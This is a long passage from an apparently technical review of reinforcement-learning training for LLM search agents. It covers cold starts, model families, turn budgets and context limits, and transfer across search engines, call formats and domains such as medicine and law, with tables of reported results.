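The 7B reasoning model made few search calls early in training. It slowly learned to make them under PPO, but its training collapsed under GRPO. Jin and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, which they say kept the model from writing calls in the required format, so it was never rewarded for searching. They may be right, but the Qwen model that outperformed it was the base model, which had no instruction tuning either. DeepSeek also built the reasoning model from a math version of Qwen2.5, so the two models differed in more than their reasoning training.

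The format bonus could not be relied on to fix this, because a model could get the full bonus without searching. The format check accepts a trajectory that goes straight from a thought to an answer. The Qwen scores come from runs with the bonus, so the reasoning models presumably had it too.

Reluctance to search probably doesn't fully explain the reasoning model's 10.0% score. The raw Qwen2.5-7B that stopped searching when it trained with random passages still scored 24.1%. The reasoning model either recalled much less or often failed to produce a usable answer.

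The trajectories could help show whether the model had trouble with the call format or tended to answer from memory. If these runs used Search-R1's program, a model that had trouble with the format would often trigger the program's fixed correction for invalid output, while one that answered from memory would do so at once and never trigger it. Another test would be to teach both models the call format from a few hundred examples, repeat the training, and check whether the gap disappears, which would mean the format was the problem.

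At 14B, both kinds of model learned to search. The gap under PPO shrank from 9 points to under 3, but it was still 17 points under GRPO. Jin and colleagues suggest that the general model wrote better queries, but accuracy and call counts don't measure query quality.

In *WebDancer*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) give further reason to doubt that reasoning models tend to avoid searching. They trained several models with a cold start followed by reinforcement learning, and tested them on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that often require browsing. Once it had learned the format, the agent built from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, got 51.5% right, compared with 40.7% for the one built from the general Qwen2.5-32B. The comparison isn't clean, because QwQ learned from examples with long reasoning and Qwen2.5 from examples with short reasoning.

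### Raw or instruction-tuned, small or large

Instruction tuning didn't improve the final score in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, although it should help a model start searching, since it teaches the model to follow a described format. With the format bonus, the base model scored higher than the instruction-tuned model in all six pairings of model size and algorithm, by 4.1 points on average. Its lead was between 5 and 6 points at 3B and 7B, and about 1 point at 14B. Without the bonus, the base model scored higher in three of the six pairings, and the average difference was only 0.3 points. This fits the earlier finding that the bonus mainly helped the base models. Perhaps instruction tuning narrows what a model tries, which would leave training less to choose from, but the study didn't measure this.

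Larger models also scored higher. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B with GRPO, tested them on Bamboogle, and report that the improvement diminished with size. They infer that search agents depend less on remembered knowledge than ordinary language models do, and more on finding information. But in their GRPO runs with the format bonus, the raw 3B, 7B and 14B models scored 30.7%, 41.1% and 51.6%, a gain of about 10 points at each step, so any slowdown must have come mainly between 14B and 32B. A smaller gain at that one step is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since a score near 50% on Bamboogle's 125 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

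They also varied the number of training questions for the raw 3B model.

| Training questions | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 26.1% | 25.8% |
| 100 | 29.5% | 30.7% |
| 1,000 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| 10,000 | 38.4% | 37.9% |

The model never learned to search when trained on a single question, but it searched steadily when trained on 100. A hundred questions can't teach a model much about the world, so the basic search routine must already have been within its reach. Larger training sets helped most on questions that need more than one search. Under PPO, increasing the set from 100 to 10,000 questions raised accuracy by 10.7 points on HotpotQA, which is made up of such questions, and by 5.8 points on NQ.

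### Training with and without a cold start

Wu and colleagues call a cold start essential. When they trained QwQ-32B by reinforcement learning alone, it solved only 5% of GAIA questions, even with three attempts at each.

The 5% result is weak evidence of how much a cold start adds to a model that can already use its tools. The same QwQ-32B, with no training and just a prompt describing the tools, answered 37.8% of questions correctly in a single attempt. This run therefore went badly wrong, either because the reinforcement learning damaged the model or because the run required a format that the model couldn't produce. The algorithm also discarded every question on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, so a model that couldn't make valid calls would have had almost nothing to learn from.

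*InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-14B using GRPO and a plain outcome reward, both with and without a cold start on trajectories from OpenAI's o3.

| Test set | Accuracy, without → with cold start | Tool calls, without → with cold start |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 3.0% → 10.0% | 9.7 → 33.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 15.8% → 18.7% | 8.2 → 20.4 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch (Chinese) | 33.3% → 35.3% | 6.8 → 16.5 |

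The agent with a cold start made more than twice as many tool calls on every set, but its accuracy rose by more than 3 points only on BrowseComp. Zhang and colleagues report that both agents learned to call their tools more often, but over training the agent without a cold start repeated its queries more, while the agent with one repeated them less. (Their caption defines the repetition ratio as distinct queries divided by all queries, which would reverse the meaning of the curve, but this is probably a mistake.) If they are right, the cold-start examples taught the agent to try something different after a failed query, and reinforcement learning strengthened this behavior.

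The choice of training questions favored the agent with a cold start. Zhang and colleagues kept questions that the model with a cold start solved in one to three of four attempts, and apparently trained the agent without one on the same set. If that agent solved such a question 5% of the time, all eight attempts would fail in 66% of groups, and it would learn nothing from those groups. An agent that succeeds half the time would get the same result on all eight attempts in under 1% of groups. The agent without a cold start might have learned more from easier questions.

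Agents also copy the length of the trajectories they are trained on. Zhang and colleagues split the o3 trajectories into those with fewer than ten tool calls and those with ten or more, and trained a model on each half without reinforcement learning. On BrowseComp, the model trained on short trajectories made 8.8 calls per question and got 2.8% right, while the one trained on long trajectories made 37.1 calls and got 7.1% right. The latter also ran out of context in 80% of its attempts.

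### Shallow starts that stay shallow

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can make up for a start with too little searching, by changing the cold start and keeping the later training the same.

Qwen3-32B, the teacher model, made 1.40 tool calls on average when simply asked to research a question, and it almost never opened a page. A student copying it would learn to search about once and answer, so the researchers gave the teacher a random plan of three to eight searches and page visits for each question. It then made 2.05 calls on average and followed the plan only 28% of the time. Adding a hint at the start of each thought, such as a suggestion that one of the links might be worth inspecting, raised the average to 4.36 calls and the rate of following the plan to 77%. The researchers kept only trajectories with correct answers and had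 another model rewrite the hints as natural-sounding thoughts.

The next experiment compared three agents: one that began with these planned examples, one with an ordinary cold start, and one with no cold start. Each agent's tool calls and accuracy were measured at 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps of reinforcement learning. All three searched more as training went on, but the two with shallow starts still made fewer calls and were less accurate than the agent that began with the planned examples.

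Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can refine an agent's searching but can't overcome a shallow start. Their 80 training steps are too few to establish that. SciLENS trained for 1,200, and a habit that starts out rare should spread slowly at first. The result does show that a shallow start is a disadvantage for a team with a limited training budget. A team could also easily choose the wrong start from early results, because the agent with planned examples at first earned less reward than the one with an ordinary cold start, and overtook it later.

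The final 8B agent averaged 58.0 out of 100 on seven question sets, compared with 51.2 for Search-R1's method and 54.7 for SimpleDeepSearcher, which also uses a cold start. The 4B agents scored 52.9, 46.2 and 50.0. Two further experiments help to explain the gain:

| Change | Multi-step questions | GPQA (science) | WebWalkerQA (websites) | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 47.5 | 47.4 | 51.0 |
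| No hints for the teacher | 60.9 | 51.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| Less random sampling in reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 45.5 |

Removing the hints lowered three of the four scores but raised the GPQA score, so the deeper examples didn't improve every result. Reducing the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, which makes the model's choices less random, hurt performance more on all four. If the model is choosing between two actions and would take one of them 5% of the time, this change cuts that chance to about 0.7%. Even a good cold start is of limited use if the less common actions it taught rarely appear in the samples.

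### Growth that belongs to the cold start

Some of the increase in searching that people attribute to reinforcement learning may come from earlier training on examples. *RACE* (Tao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to answer questions about images using image and web searches. It used 12,000 trajectories from a stronger model, without adding any reinforcement learning. Across four benchmarks, the trained agent made between 3.0 and 20.4 more tool calls per trajectory. If a reinforcement learning stage had followed and only the original and final agents had been compared, all of those extra calls would have appeared to result from reinforcement learning.

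Larger increases in calls also did not reliably come with larger gains in accuracy. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks rose from 53.5% to 56.0%. Calls increased most on MM-BrowseComp, where accuracy rose by 2.2 points, the smallest gain of the four.

Comparing only the first and last versions of an agent can wrongly credit reinforcement learning with changes caused by supervised training. The WebSeer agent, built by He and colleagues, made more tool calls at the end of training than at the start, but the whole increase came from supervised training, and reinforcement learning then reduced the number of calls. Wu and colleagues likewise found that supervised training alone made their 32B Qwen2.5 agent act more often, which they attributed to the training examples. Showing that reinforcement learning made an agent search more therefore requires a count taken after the initial supervised training,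 known as the cold start. Search-R1, ReSearch and DeepResearcher had no cold start, so it can't account for the growth in their searching.

### How much depends on Qwen

Every model trained in these five studies comes from the Qwen family, including the ones DeepSeek retrained. Earlier experiments with Meta's Llama models suggest that the basic routine of searching, reading and answering isn't unique to Qwen. The 3B Llama agents did slightly better than the 3B Qwen agents when trained with the Search-R1 method in Lin and colleagues' study, and when trained with ZeroSearch's simulated search engine. Fan and colleagues' 8B Llama model handled real search results worse than their 7B Qwen model, but both had trained on search results they wrote themselves.

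Whether a model checks its work may depend more on the model family. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Qwen improved far more. Before this training, it already verified its results and backtracked from dead ends often, which Llama seldom did. After Llama learned these habits from examples, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

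The Countdown result makes it harder to generalize from DeepResearcher, though Countdown involves no searching and so doesn't show that Qwen is unusually inclined to look for a second source. If DeepResearcher's cross-checking grew from a habit its Qwen starting model already had, as the *Baby Driver* trajectory suggests, the same reward might produce little cross-checking in a Llama model of the same size. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong found that reinforcement learning alone produced no such verification in a small Qwen3 model or a small Llama model, so starting from a Qwen model isn't enough to make the behavior emerge.

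## Experiments on turn budgets and context limits

A search agent trains under a context limit and a *turn budget*, the maximum number of turns it may take on one question. Developers set these limits partly to save computing time. In *Vision-DeepResearch* (2026), which allows 50 turns and 64,000 tokens, a few long trajectories took up most of a batch's running time. But the limits also determine which attempts can earn a reward, so they affect what the agent learns.

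### A question that doesn't fit

Suppose a question takes 16 search calls to answer, but training ends every attempt after ten. Unless the agent guesses the answer, every attempt scores 0 and the agent learns nothing from the question. If the other training questions take three calls each, only those affect how long it searches, so it learns to stop after about three calls and may also stop too early on questions that need more.

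An occasional lucky guess makes the problem worse by encouraging the agent to guess early. Suppose seven attempts search until the limit and score 0, while an eighth guesses correctly after two calls and scores 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each long search gets −0.38.

Some teams save computing time by dropping any question on which all attempts earn the same reward. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) do this for their agent ASearcher in *Beyond Ten Turns*. With a tight budget, such a filter would remove the mislabelled questions, but it would also unintentionally remove the 16-call ones.

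A limit on turns is looser than a limit on calls. The agent in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) can send up to three queries per turn, so it could fit 16 calls into six turns. But it would have to write some of those queries before seeing the results of the others, which doesn't work when each query depends on the previous one's results.

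### Zero, a penalty or exclusion

Developers also have to decide what to do with an attempt that reaches the limit without an answer. The simplest option is to score it 0, like a wrong answer. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, subtract 0.1 when there is no final answer in the required format. In *VSearcher* (2026), whose agent searches with images and text, attempts that exceed its limits, such as 30 tool calls, count towards the group's average, but the model doesn't train on them.

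The table shows the resulting advantages in two GRPO groups of eight attempts each. Group A has two correct answers, two wrong answers and four cut-off attempts. Group B has four wrong answers and four cut-off attempts. The penalty is 0.1, and rewards can fall below zero.

| Treatment | A: correct | A: wrong | A: cut off | B: wrong | B: cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
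| Penalized | +1.73 | −0.43 | −0.65 | +1 | −1 |
| Excluded | +1.73 | −0.58 | none | 0 | none |

If running out of turns scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, the agent does best to guess before the limit. The penalty strengthens this incentive, most of all in group B. GRPO's scaling turns the 0.1 difference into a full-sized advantage for giving any answer at all, as it does with the small deduction for each search call. This could help an agent that delays answering unnecessarily but harm one that needs more turns.

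Exclusion removes the direct pressure against long attempts, but it also means that training never discourages an agent from going in circles until the program stops it. Since only attempts that fit the budget can earn a reward, the agent still gets no practice in longer searches that succeed.

Some programs avoid the problem by making the agent answer when its turns run out, with whatever it has found. The agent then loses nothing by using its whole budget.

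### A pile-up at six turns

Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MTA-Agent*, use such a forced answer. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer questions about images with web search, reverse image search and other tools, allowing six turns in both training and testing. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 54.6% for the 32B model, and the agent's searches became longer:

| | Before training | After training |
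|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 2.27 | 4.28 |
| Most common endings | one turn (32%), two turns (30%) | six turns (32%), three turns (24%), four turns (21%) |
| Trajectories that use web search | 72% | 99% |
| Trajectories that use reverse image search | 55% | 79% |

Before training, 62% of trajectories stopped within two turns. After training, the largest group ended at the six-turn limit. Some of those trajectories may have needed exactly six turns, but others might have gone on longer, and there is no way to tell them apart from the data. The average of 4.28 turns therefore understates how long the agent would search without the limit. The trajectories that stopped before the limit averaged about 3.5 turns. If the rest had continued to an average of ten, the overall average would have been about 5.6.

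The distribution also doesn't show how deep a search the agent learned to prefer. Training never rewarded or penalized a seventh turn, so what the agent would do with one depends on how its behavior in the first six generalizes.

The stopping rule also makes the change in search behavior harder to interpret. The program ends a search early only if the agent asks to stop and states a confidence above 0.7, or if two tool calls in a row fail. An agent that learned to state lower confidence, or to make fewer invalid calls, would take more turns even if it had not become more thorough. Peng and colleagues describe the change as a move to systematic, persistent search. The tool figures fit that description, but splitting the trajectories by reason for stopping would test it better.

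### Larger budgets

Gao, Fu and colleagues argue that limits of ten turns or fewer prevent agents from learning complex strategies. They allowed 32 turns for 7B and 14B models and 128 for an agent built on QwQ-32B. To make this practical, their system updates the model as soon as enough attempts have finished, without waiting for the slowest.

The 7B agent came to send about six queries per question, more than Search-R1's limit of four actions but far fewer than 32. It never learned to open web pages properly, whereas the 14B agent did late in training. The QwQ agent reached around 40 tool calls by step 200, and some of its training trajectories exceeded 100 calls.

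The QwQ agent scored 58.7% on GAIA, compared with 28.6% for a 32B version of Search-R1. Most of that gap has little to do with the turn budget, because QwQ already scored about 44% with ASearcher's tools before reinforcement learning. Training added 15 points, which came from new questions and a new reward signal as well as from the turn budget.

The choice of questions seems to have mattered too. In a second stage of training, Gao, Fu and colleagues kept only questions that took at least five tool calls. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.7% on GAIA and from 42.1% to 51.1% on xbench-DeepSearch, although the turn limit stayed at 128. Some of this gain may come from longer training.

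*WebExplorer*'s developers raised the budget in stages:

| Stage | Context limit | Turn budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64K | 50 |
| 2 | 96K | 75 |
| 3 | 128K | 100 |

Raising the budget in stages saves compute early in training, when the agent gains little from a long search and would waste the extra budget on confused attempts. Later stages let it work on questions that need longer searches, once it can benefit from the larger budget. A sensible time to raise the limit is when many otherwise promising attempts are hitting it.

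During this training, the 8B agent went from about 11 tool calls per trajectory to over 16, and its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 7.9% to 15.7%. *WebExplorer* presents the two increases as strongly correlated, but both could reflect longer training. The agent's trajectories grew to over 40,000 tokens, or roughly 2,500 per call. At that rate, a 64K context would fill after about 25 calls, so the context limit mattered more than the turn budget. The average trajectory would have fitted within the first stage's limits, so raising the limits later could only have helped longer ones. To measure the effect of raising them, the team would have to train a second agent for just as long with the context limit fixed at 64K.

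The MiroMind team went further in *MiroThinker* (2025), allowing up to 600 tool calls in a 256K context. That leaves about 430 tokens per call, so the program has to remove old search results to make room. The 72B agent scored 47.1% on BrowseComp, and the team reported that performance improved predictably with deeper interaction. The team's *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), however, states that longer trajectories don't reliably improve performance and can accumulate errors. It reports that the newer agent outperformed version 1.5 in fewer turns.

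### The same agent with half the context

*LexiHorizon* isolates the effect of the budget much better. Nong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on live web search with a context budget of either 64K or 128K and changed no other settings. Both agents kept only the five latest tool results in full. A third agent had 128K and kept every result. An answer counts as "valid" if the agent completed it in usable form, whether or not it was correct.

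| Agent | xbench-DeepSearch | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% | 87.6% |
| 128K, old results dropped | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% | 99.9% |
| 64K, old results dropped | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 67.0% |
| 128K, all results kept | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 96.0% |

Training with a 64K budget left the agent far worse than it was before training. Many attempts hit the limit, and then the agent's responses became much shorter and it used tools far less. Its reward and entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) both fell to near zero. With a 128K budget, tool calls rose gradually and leveled off.

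Because cut-off attempts fail, training should favor shorter searches and more guesses, but the 64K agent often produced no valid answer. It seems to have collapsed before it could learn to stop in time, since there is little success to reinforce once nearly every attempt fails. Repeating the run with other random seeds would show how reliably the 64K limit causes this.

It's also unclear what the budget counted. In tests of the 128K agent that dropped old results, the text left in the context at the end averaged 19,303 tokens, and 95% of trajectories stayed below about 28,300, so a 64K limit on that text should seldom have mattered. Dropping results cut the context by 79.1%, which suggests that trajectories averaged about 90,000 tokens before removal. The limit probably applied to the full trajectory, in which case the experiment shows that cutting off long searches is harmful, not that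 the model needed more than 64K of context at once.

### When the program drops old results

The two 128K agents differ only in how they treat old results. Dropping them raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points. During training, reward rose steadily for the agent that dropped old results but stayed mostly flat for the agent that kept everything. In tests, the agent that dropped results averaged 54.9 tool calls, compared with 29.5 for the other.

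Nong and colleagues suggest that old results distract the model from its current search. That is plausible, but dropping old results also frees space in the context. When they were kept, the longest 5% of trajectories reached at least 120,800 tokens, close to the limit. Some of the extra calls might also be attempts to recover pages that the agent had read and lost. Each agent presumably handled old results the same way in testing as in training, so the difference may come partly from a cleaner context at test time. Testing each agent both with and without old results would separate these effects.

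Removing old search results from the context makes note-taking more useful. The agent's thoughts and queries stay in the context, but each search result is removed after five more tool calls, so a fact remains only if the agent wrote it down. Attempts with better notes should succeed more often, and training can then reinforce note-taking. Nong and colleagues found 55 trajectories in which a removed result contained evidence for the answer, and the agent had recorded that evidence in 44 of them. The other 11 all had more than 40 tool calls. Among the 32 trajectories of that length, the agent recorded the evidence in only 21. Nong and colleagues didn't report the same figure for the model before training, so it isn't known whether the agent learned to take these notes during training.

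Training has to reward actions that the model chose while reading results that were later removed from its context. LexiHorizon's training procedure therefore computes the probability of each thought and query from the shortened context the model had at that moment, and assigns the trajectory's advantage to all of them. The removed results were never part of the loss, so removing them doesn't prevent earlier actions from being rewarded.

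ASearcher's QwQ agent also drops some of its own writing from its context. It replaces its full thoughts with short summaries, keeps the tool calls, and sees only the latest 25,000 characters of this history. Gao, Fu and colleagues still train on everything the model wrote, including its thoughts and its summaries of web pages. A summary that preserved the decisive fact is therefore reinforced when the answer is right, but averaging over tokens weakens that reinforcement in long trajectories. If each call takes about the same amount of writing, a query in a successful 40-call attempt is reinforced about a tenth as strongly as one in a successful four-call attempt.

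*FALCA* (2026) addresses the weak signal by also scoring individual turns, and it splits each trajectory into segments wherever the agent compressed its context. A step in an early segment can then earn credit for its own quality, though this credit is only as accurate as the scores.

*LexiHorizon* also describes a more drastic measure for attempts that grow too long. The program discards everything except the instructions and the question, and the agent starts again. The abandoned part doesn't enter the update, so training neither rewards nor penalizes it. The agent doesn't remember it, so it could repeat the same mistake.

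### Hard questions or full budgets

Agents with large turn budgets do not always use them up, so budget alone does not explain longer trajectories, which may also reflect hard questions that need more searching. ASearcher's 7B agent sent about six queries with 32 turns available, and WebExplorer averaged 16 calls with room for more. When Lee and colleagues retrained Search-R1 with 32 turns, it made 3.24 searches per HotpotQA question. A larger budget allows long searches, but the questions and the reward also have to make them worthwhile.

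Gao, Fu and colleagues also forced their trained QwQ agent to take a minimum number of turns, and its average accuracy on three benchmarks rose as they raised the minimum. The agent had therefore been stopping too early on some questions rather than padding its searches to fill the budget. Liu and Zhu's estimate for a 20-episode limit also implies that some correct answers depend on long searches.

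Some evidence also points to habit. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) reports that training on software tasks raised an agent's average from 18 turns to 25, and that the agent then made more search calls than its base model on BrowseComp-Plus, though it had never trained on such questions. The agent may have learned that persistence generally helps, or just to keep going. Persistence can also leave an agent with nothing to submit, as in the 38% of attempts that Tongyi DeepResearch ended without an answer.

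LexiHorizon's reward may also contribute to its long searches. It raises the score for a correct or partly correct answer by up to 15%, depending on the number of tool calls. However, this bonus stops growing after 30 calls, and the agent averaged 54.9, so the bonus doesn't directly reward the calls beyond 30.

The pile-up of MTA-Agent's trajectories at six turns fits both explanations. Testing the trained agent on the same questions with a limit of 12 turns would help distinguish them. If the agent needed more turns, trajectories that used to end at six should spread over seven, eight or nine turns and become more accurate, while those that ended at three should stay about the same. If it was using up its turn budget regardless of need, the pile-up would move to 12 with little gain in accuracy.

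## Transfer tests across search engines, tools and subjects

The search engine, the format for calling tools, and the kind of question usually all change when a trained agent is used outside the laboratory. Test results are easier to interpret when only one of these changes at a time. Accuracy and behavior can also transfer separately. An agent may score as well as before while searching quite differently, or search the same way but score worse because its habits are no longer effective.

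### A different engine after training

Jin and colleagues trained agents with BM25, approximate dense retrieval or exact dense retrieval, then tested each one with all three engines and with Google. The 512 test questions were the 125 in Bamboogle, 198 hard multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, and 189 from SimpleQA.

| Question set | Engine in training | Tested with BM25 | Dense, approximate | Dense, exact | Google |
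|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | BM25 | 28.0% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| | Dense, approximate | 24.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 52.8% |
| | Dense, exact | 31.2% | 40.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |
| GPQA | BM25 | 27.3% | 29.3% | 32.3% | 31.3% |
| | Dense, approximate | 29.8% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| | Dense, exact | 31.3% | 29.8% | 28.8% | 29.3% |
| SimpleQA | BM25 | 24.3% | 15.9% | 25.9% | 54.0% |
| | Dense, approximate | 27.0% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 60.3% |
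| | Dense, exact | 24.9% | 19.6% | 26.5% | 60.3% |

The search engine used in testing affects scores far more than the one used in training. On Bamboogle, the three agents' average score rises from 27.7% with BM25 to 52.8% with Google, while the agents differ by only about two points when their scores are averaged over the four test engines. The agent trained with BM25 scored 28.0% when tested with BM25, and the agent trained with exact dense retrieval scored 42.4% when tested with exact dense retrieval. The BM25-trained agent also scored 42.4% when tested with exact dense retrieval.

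The agents also show no sign of having specialized in the engines they trained with. The agent trained with a given local engine came first in only one of the nine combinations of question set and engine, compared with the three expected by chance.

With Google, the Bamboogle scores rise with the quality of the training engine, from 49.6% to 52.8% to 56.0%. These scores represent 62, 66 and 70 correct answers, and a gap of eight is only about one standard error if the scores came from separate samples. GPQA scores hardly change, and none of the agents does much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPQA's questions were written to be hard to answer with a Google search.

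Using Google more than doubles the score on SimpleQA. The three local engines rank passages from the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, whereas Google searches the whole web, so the comparison changes both the pages available and how they are ranked. Some of the gain probably comes from pages that the Wikipedia copy lacks.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the agents generalize well across engines. That seems right for accuracy, but we can't tell from the scores whether the agents changed how they search. The BM25 agent had learned to send extra queries to make up for poor results. With a better engine, it may have sent fewer queries or kept sending ones it no longer needed. The most informative test would have used the agent that trained on random passages and stopped searching, since it would have to start searching again to benefit from Google.

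### A call format the agent did not expect

An agent also learns the exact form of a search call, which another program may not accept. In Liu and Zhu's comparison of six agents, the shared program expected each query as a single piece of text. Tongyi DeepResearch had learned to send a list, and the program rejected 11.3% of its search calls, compared with at most 0.3% for each of the other five agents.

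Most of the agent's calls succeeded, so it was able to depart from its old format. It may have followed the new instructions with occasional lapses, or it may have corrected itself after an error message. If the failures cluster at the start of trajectories, the second explanation is more likely.

The rejected calls also distorted the measures of behavior. Tongyi DeepResearch seemed to repeat its previous query on 4.8% of moves, almost as often as gpt-oss-120b, but the figure fell to 1.5% when Liu and Zhu excluded those calls. Its average of one query per turn may also be misleading, because a list can hold several queries and the program could not use lists. Liu and Zhu attribute the 38% of attempts that ended without an answer mainly to search results filling the context, not to the format.

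Mismatches of this kind could affect many published comparisons. *QuarkMedSearch* notes that most open agent models lack official evaluation scripts for search, so prompts and test environments differ considerably between models. A rival agent's low score may partly reflect how well it works with a test program that its own developers didn't write.

### Held-out questions from the same encyclopedia

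Most claims that search training generalizes rest on a much smaller change, in which the questions are new but the agent uses the same search engine, writes the same kind of call and gives the same kind of short answer. Studies usually train on NQ and HotpotQA and call the other question sets "out-of-domain". *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) still counts MuSiQue as out-of-domain, with a local retrieval service modeled on Search-R1's. Search-R1 even uses the same copy of Wikipedia for training and testing.

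The experiment by Jin and colleagues on the number of training questions shows how little the label means. These are the scores of their 3B model under PPO:

| Set | Kind | In training? | 100 questions | 10,000 questions | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | single-step | yes | 37.2% | 43.0% | 5.8 |
| TriviaQA | single-step | no | 54.9% | 59.4% | 4.5 |
| PopQA | single-step | no | 38.2% | 44.5% | 6.3 |
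| HotpotQA | multi-step | yes | 26.2% | 36.9% | 10.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | multi-step | no | 27.9% | 38.3% | 10.4 |
| MuSiQue | multi-step | no | 6.3% | 15.5% | 9.2 |
| Bamboogle | multi-step | no | 16.1% | 31.5% | 15.4 |

The gains depend on whether a question takes several steps, and hardly at all on whether its dataset was used in training, though this pattern is less clear under GRPO. This pattern is good evidence that the agent didn't just memorize answers to its training questions. It also means the held-out datasets test almost the same skill as the training datasets, so good scores on them, including DeepResearcher's on PopQA and Bamboogle, are weak evidence of how well an agent would do in medicine or law. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists generalization across domains among the field's open problems.

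### From encyclopedia questions to medicine

*s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test. Its agent only gathers documents, and Claude 3 Haiku, whose weights stay fixed, writes the answer. Claude also answered using documents found by Search-R1, so differences in the scores reflect the agents' skill at searching rather than answering. Both agents had trained on NQ and HotpotQA. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or a model judge accepted it.

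| Who gathers the documents | Six general sets | Five medical sets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 38.9% | 65.3% |
| One search with the original question | 51.1% | 65.1% |
| Untrained 7B model, prompted to reason and search in turn | 54.0% | 65.8% |
| Search-R1, 7B | 57.8% | 63.5% |
| s3, 7B | 58.9% | 68.3% |

Search-R1 loses its 6.7-point lead over a single search in medicine, where it trails by 1.6 points. It also trails the untrained model there, which is the closest comparison available to before and after training. Nearly all of the 1.6-point gap comes from one of the five sets, the medical part of the MMLU exam questions, where Search-R1 scored 69.3% and a single search scored 77.9%. On the other four sets together, the two are about level, so the advantage from training disappeared there too.

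s3 kept a lead of 3.2 points in medicine, so training on encyclopedia questions can help elsewhere. Its reward was the gain in a frozen model's accuracy over what a single search would give, so it depended on the documents the agent gathered and not on how the agent worded an answer. It also always begins with the results for the original question, a safe starting point that Search-R1 lacks.

All these agents searched Wikipedia, which added little to Claude's existing medical knowledge. Even the documents that s3 gathered raised Claude's score by only three points. An agent's search habits could therefore transfer perfectly and still improve the score very little. When Jiang and colleagues added medical abstracts and textbooks to the collection, the score with a single BM25 search rose from 64.6% to 74.5%. As with Google, better material raised the score more than any of the training methods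 did.

### Training within a scientific subject

Another option is to train on the subject itself. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) applied Search-R1's method to about 55,000 questions a language model generated from biomedical abstracts. It then tested the agents on held-out questions of the same kind and on 1,609 human-written ones from the BioASQ challenge, using the same 16 million abstracts. The figures for the untrained model come from Search-o1, which prompts the same instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model to search.

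| Model | Generated questions, untrained → trained | Human-written questions, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30.8% → 41.6% | 29.4% → 35.5% |
| 7B | 36.5% → 51.0% | 31.5% → 44.8% |

Most of the improvement carried over to human-written questions, especially for the larger model. The subject and the collection stayed the same, so this shows transfer only between styles of question. The choice of search engine mattered less than it had on general questions. BM25 and dense retrieval scored within two points of each other in every experiment, perhaps because biomedical questions have to include technical terms that a word-matching engine can find.

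The trajectories in *PaperSearchQA* became less varied over training. The agents increasingly picked out the keywords, searched, and answered with little reasoning about the results. The paper suggests that the training questions may have been too uniform. Each of those questions needs only one document, so the same routine could work poorly on a question that needs several.

The agents also sometimes wrote down an answer from memory and said they would verify it. This resembles cross-checking, but they searched even when they knew the answer, so they might have made the same search without intending to verify anything.

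### A habit that carried over in law

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts how often a legal research agent includes the year in its search queries, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The agent, LegalSearch-R1, is Qwen2.5-7B trained to answer questions about Chinese law, where the right answer often depends on which version of a statute was in force. It can search the web or a database of statutes that uses any date in the query to filter out the wrong versions. Including the year therefore helps the agent answer correctly, although it isn't directly rewarded for doing so.

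During 112 training steps, the number of queries with an explicit date rose from about 100 to over 250. In testing, the agent sent 502 dated queries on the seven tasks it had trained on, which contain 527 questions that mention a year. On six kinds of examination it had never seen, it sent 537 dated queries for 571 such questions. The ratios are 0.95 and 0.94, so the habit seems to have transferred in full. It is easier to transfer than knowing when the evidence is sufficient, because the agent only has to copy a year from the question.

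The accuracy figures are less clear. Across the seven familiar tasks, the average score rose from 33.9 for the untrained model to 55.9 after training. But the untrained model had no tools, and one task requires the exact text of a statute, which the database supplies. Without that task, the average rises from 33.5 to 49.1. On the unfamiliar examinations, LegalSearch-R1 scored 63.7%, ten points above the best rival search agent. Fan and colleagues had retrained the rivals on the same legal questions, so their scores don't show how an agent trained on an encyclopedia would perform on legal questions.

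Habits can also transfer to settings where they do harm. Pezzuti and colleagues recorded agents returning to old queries more often on unfamiliar questions. In experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, refusals spread from one subject to another. A transfer test for abstention would need answerable and unanswerable questions in both the old subject and the new one.

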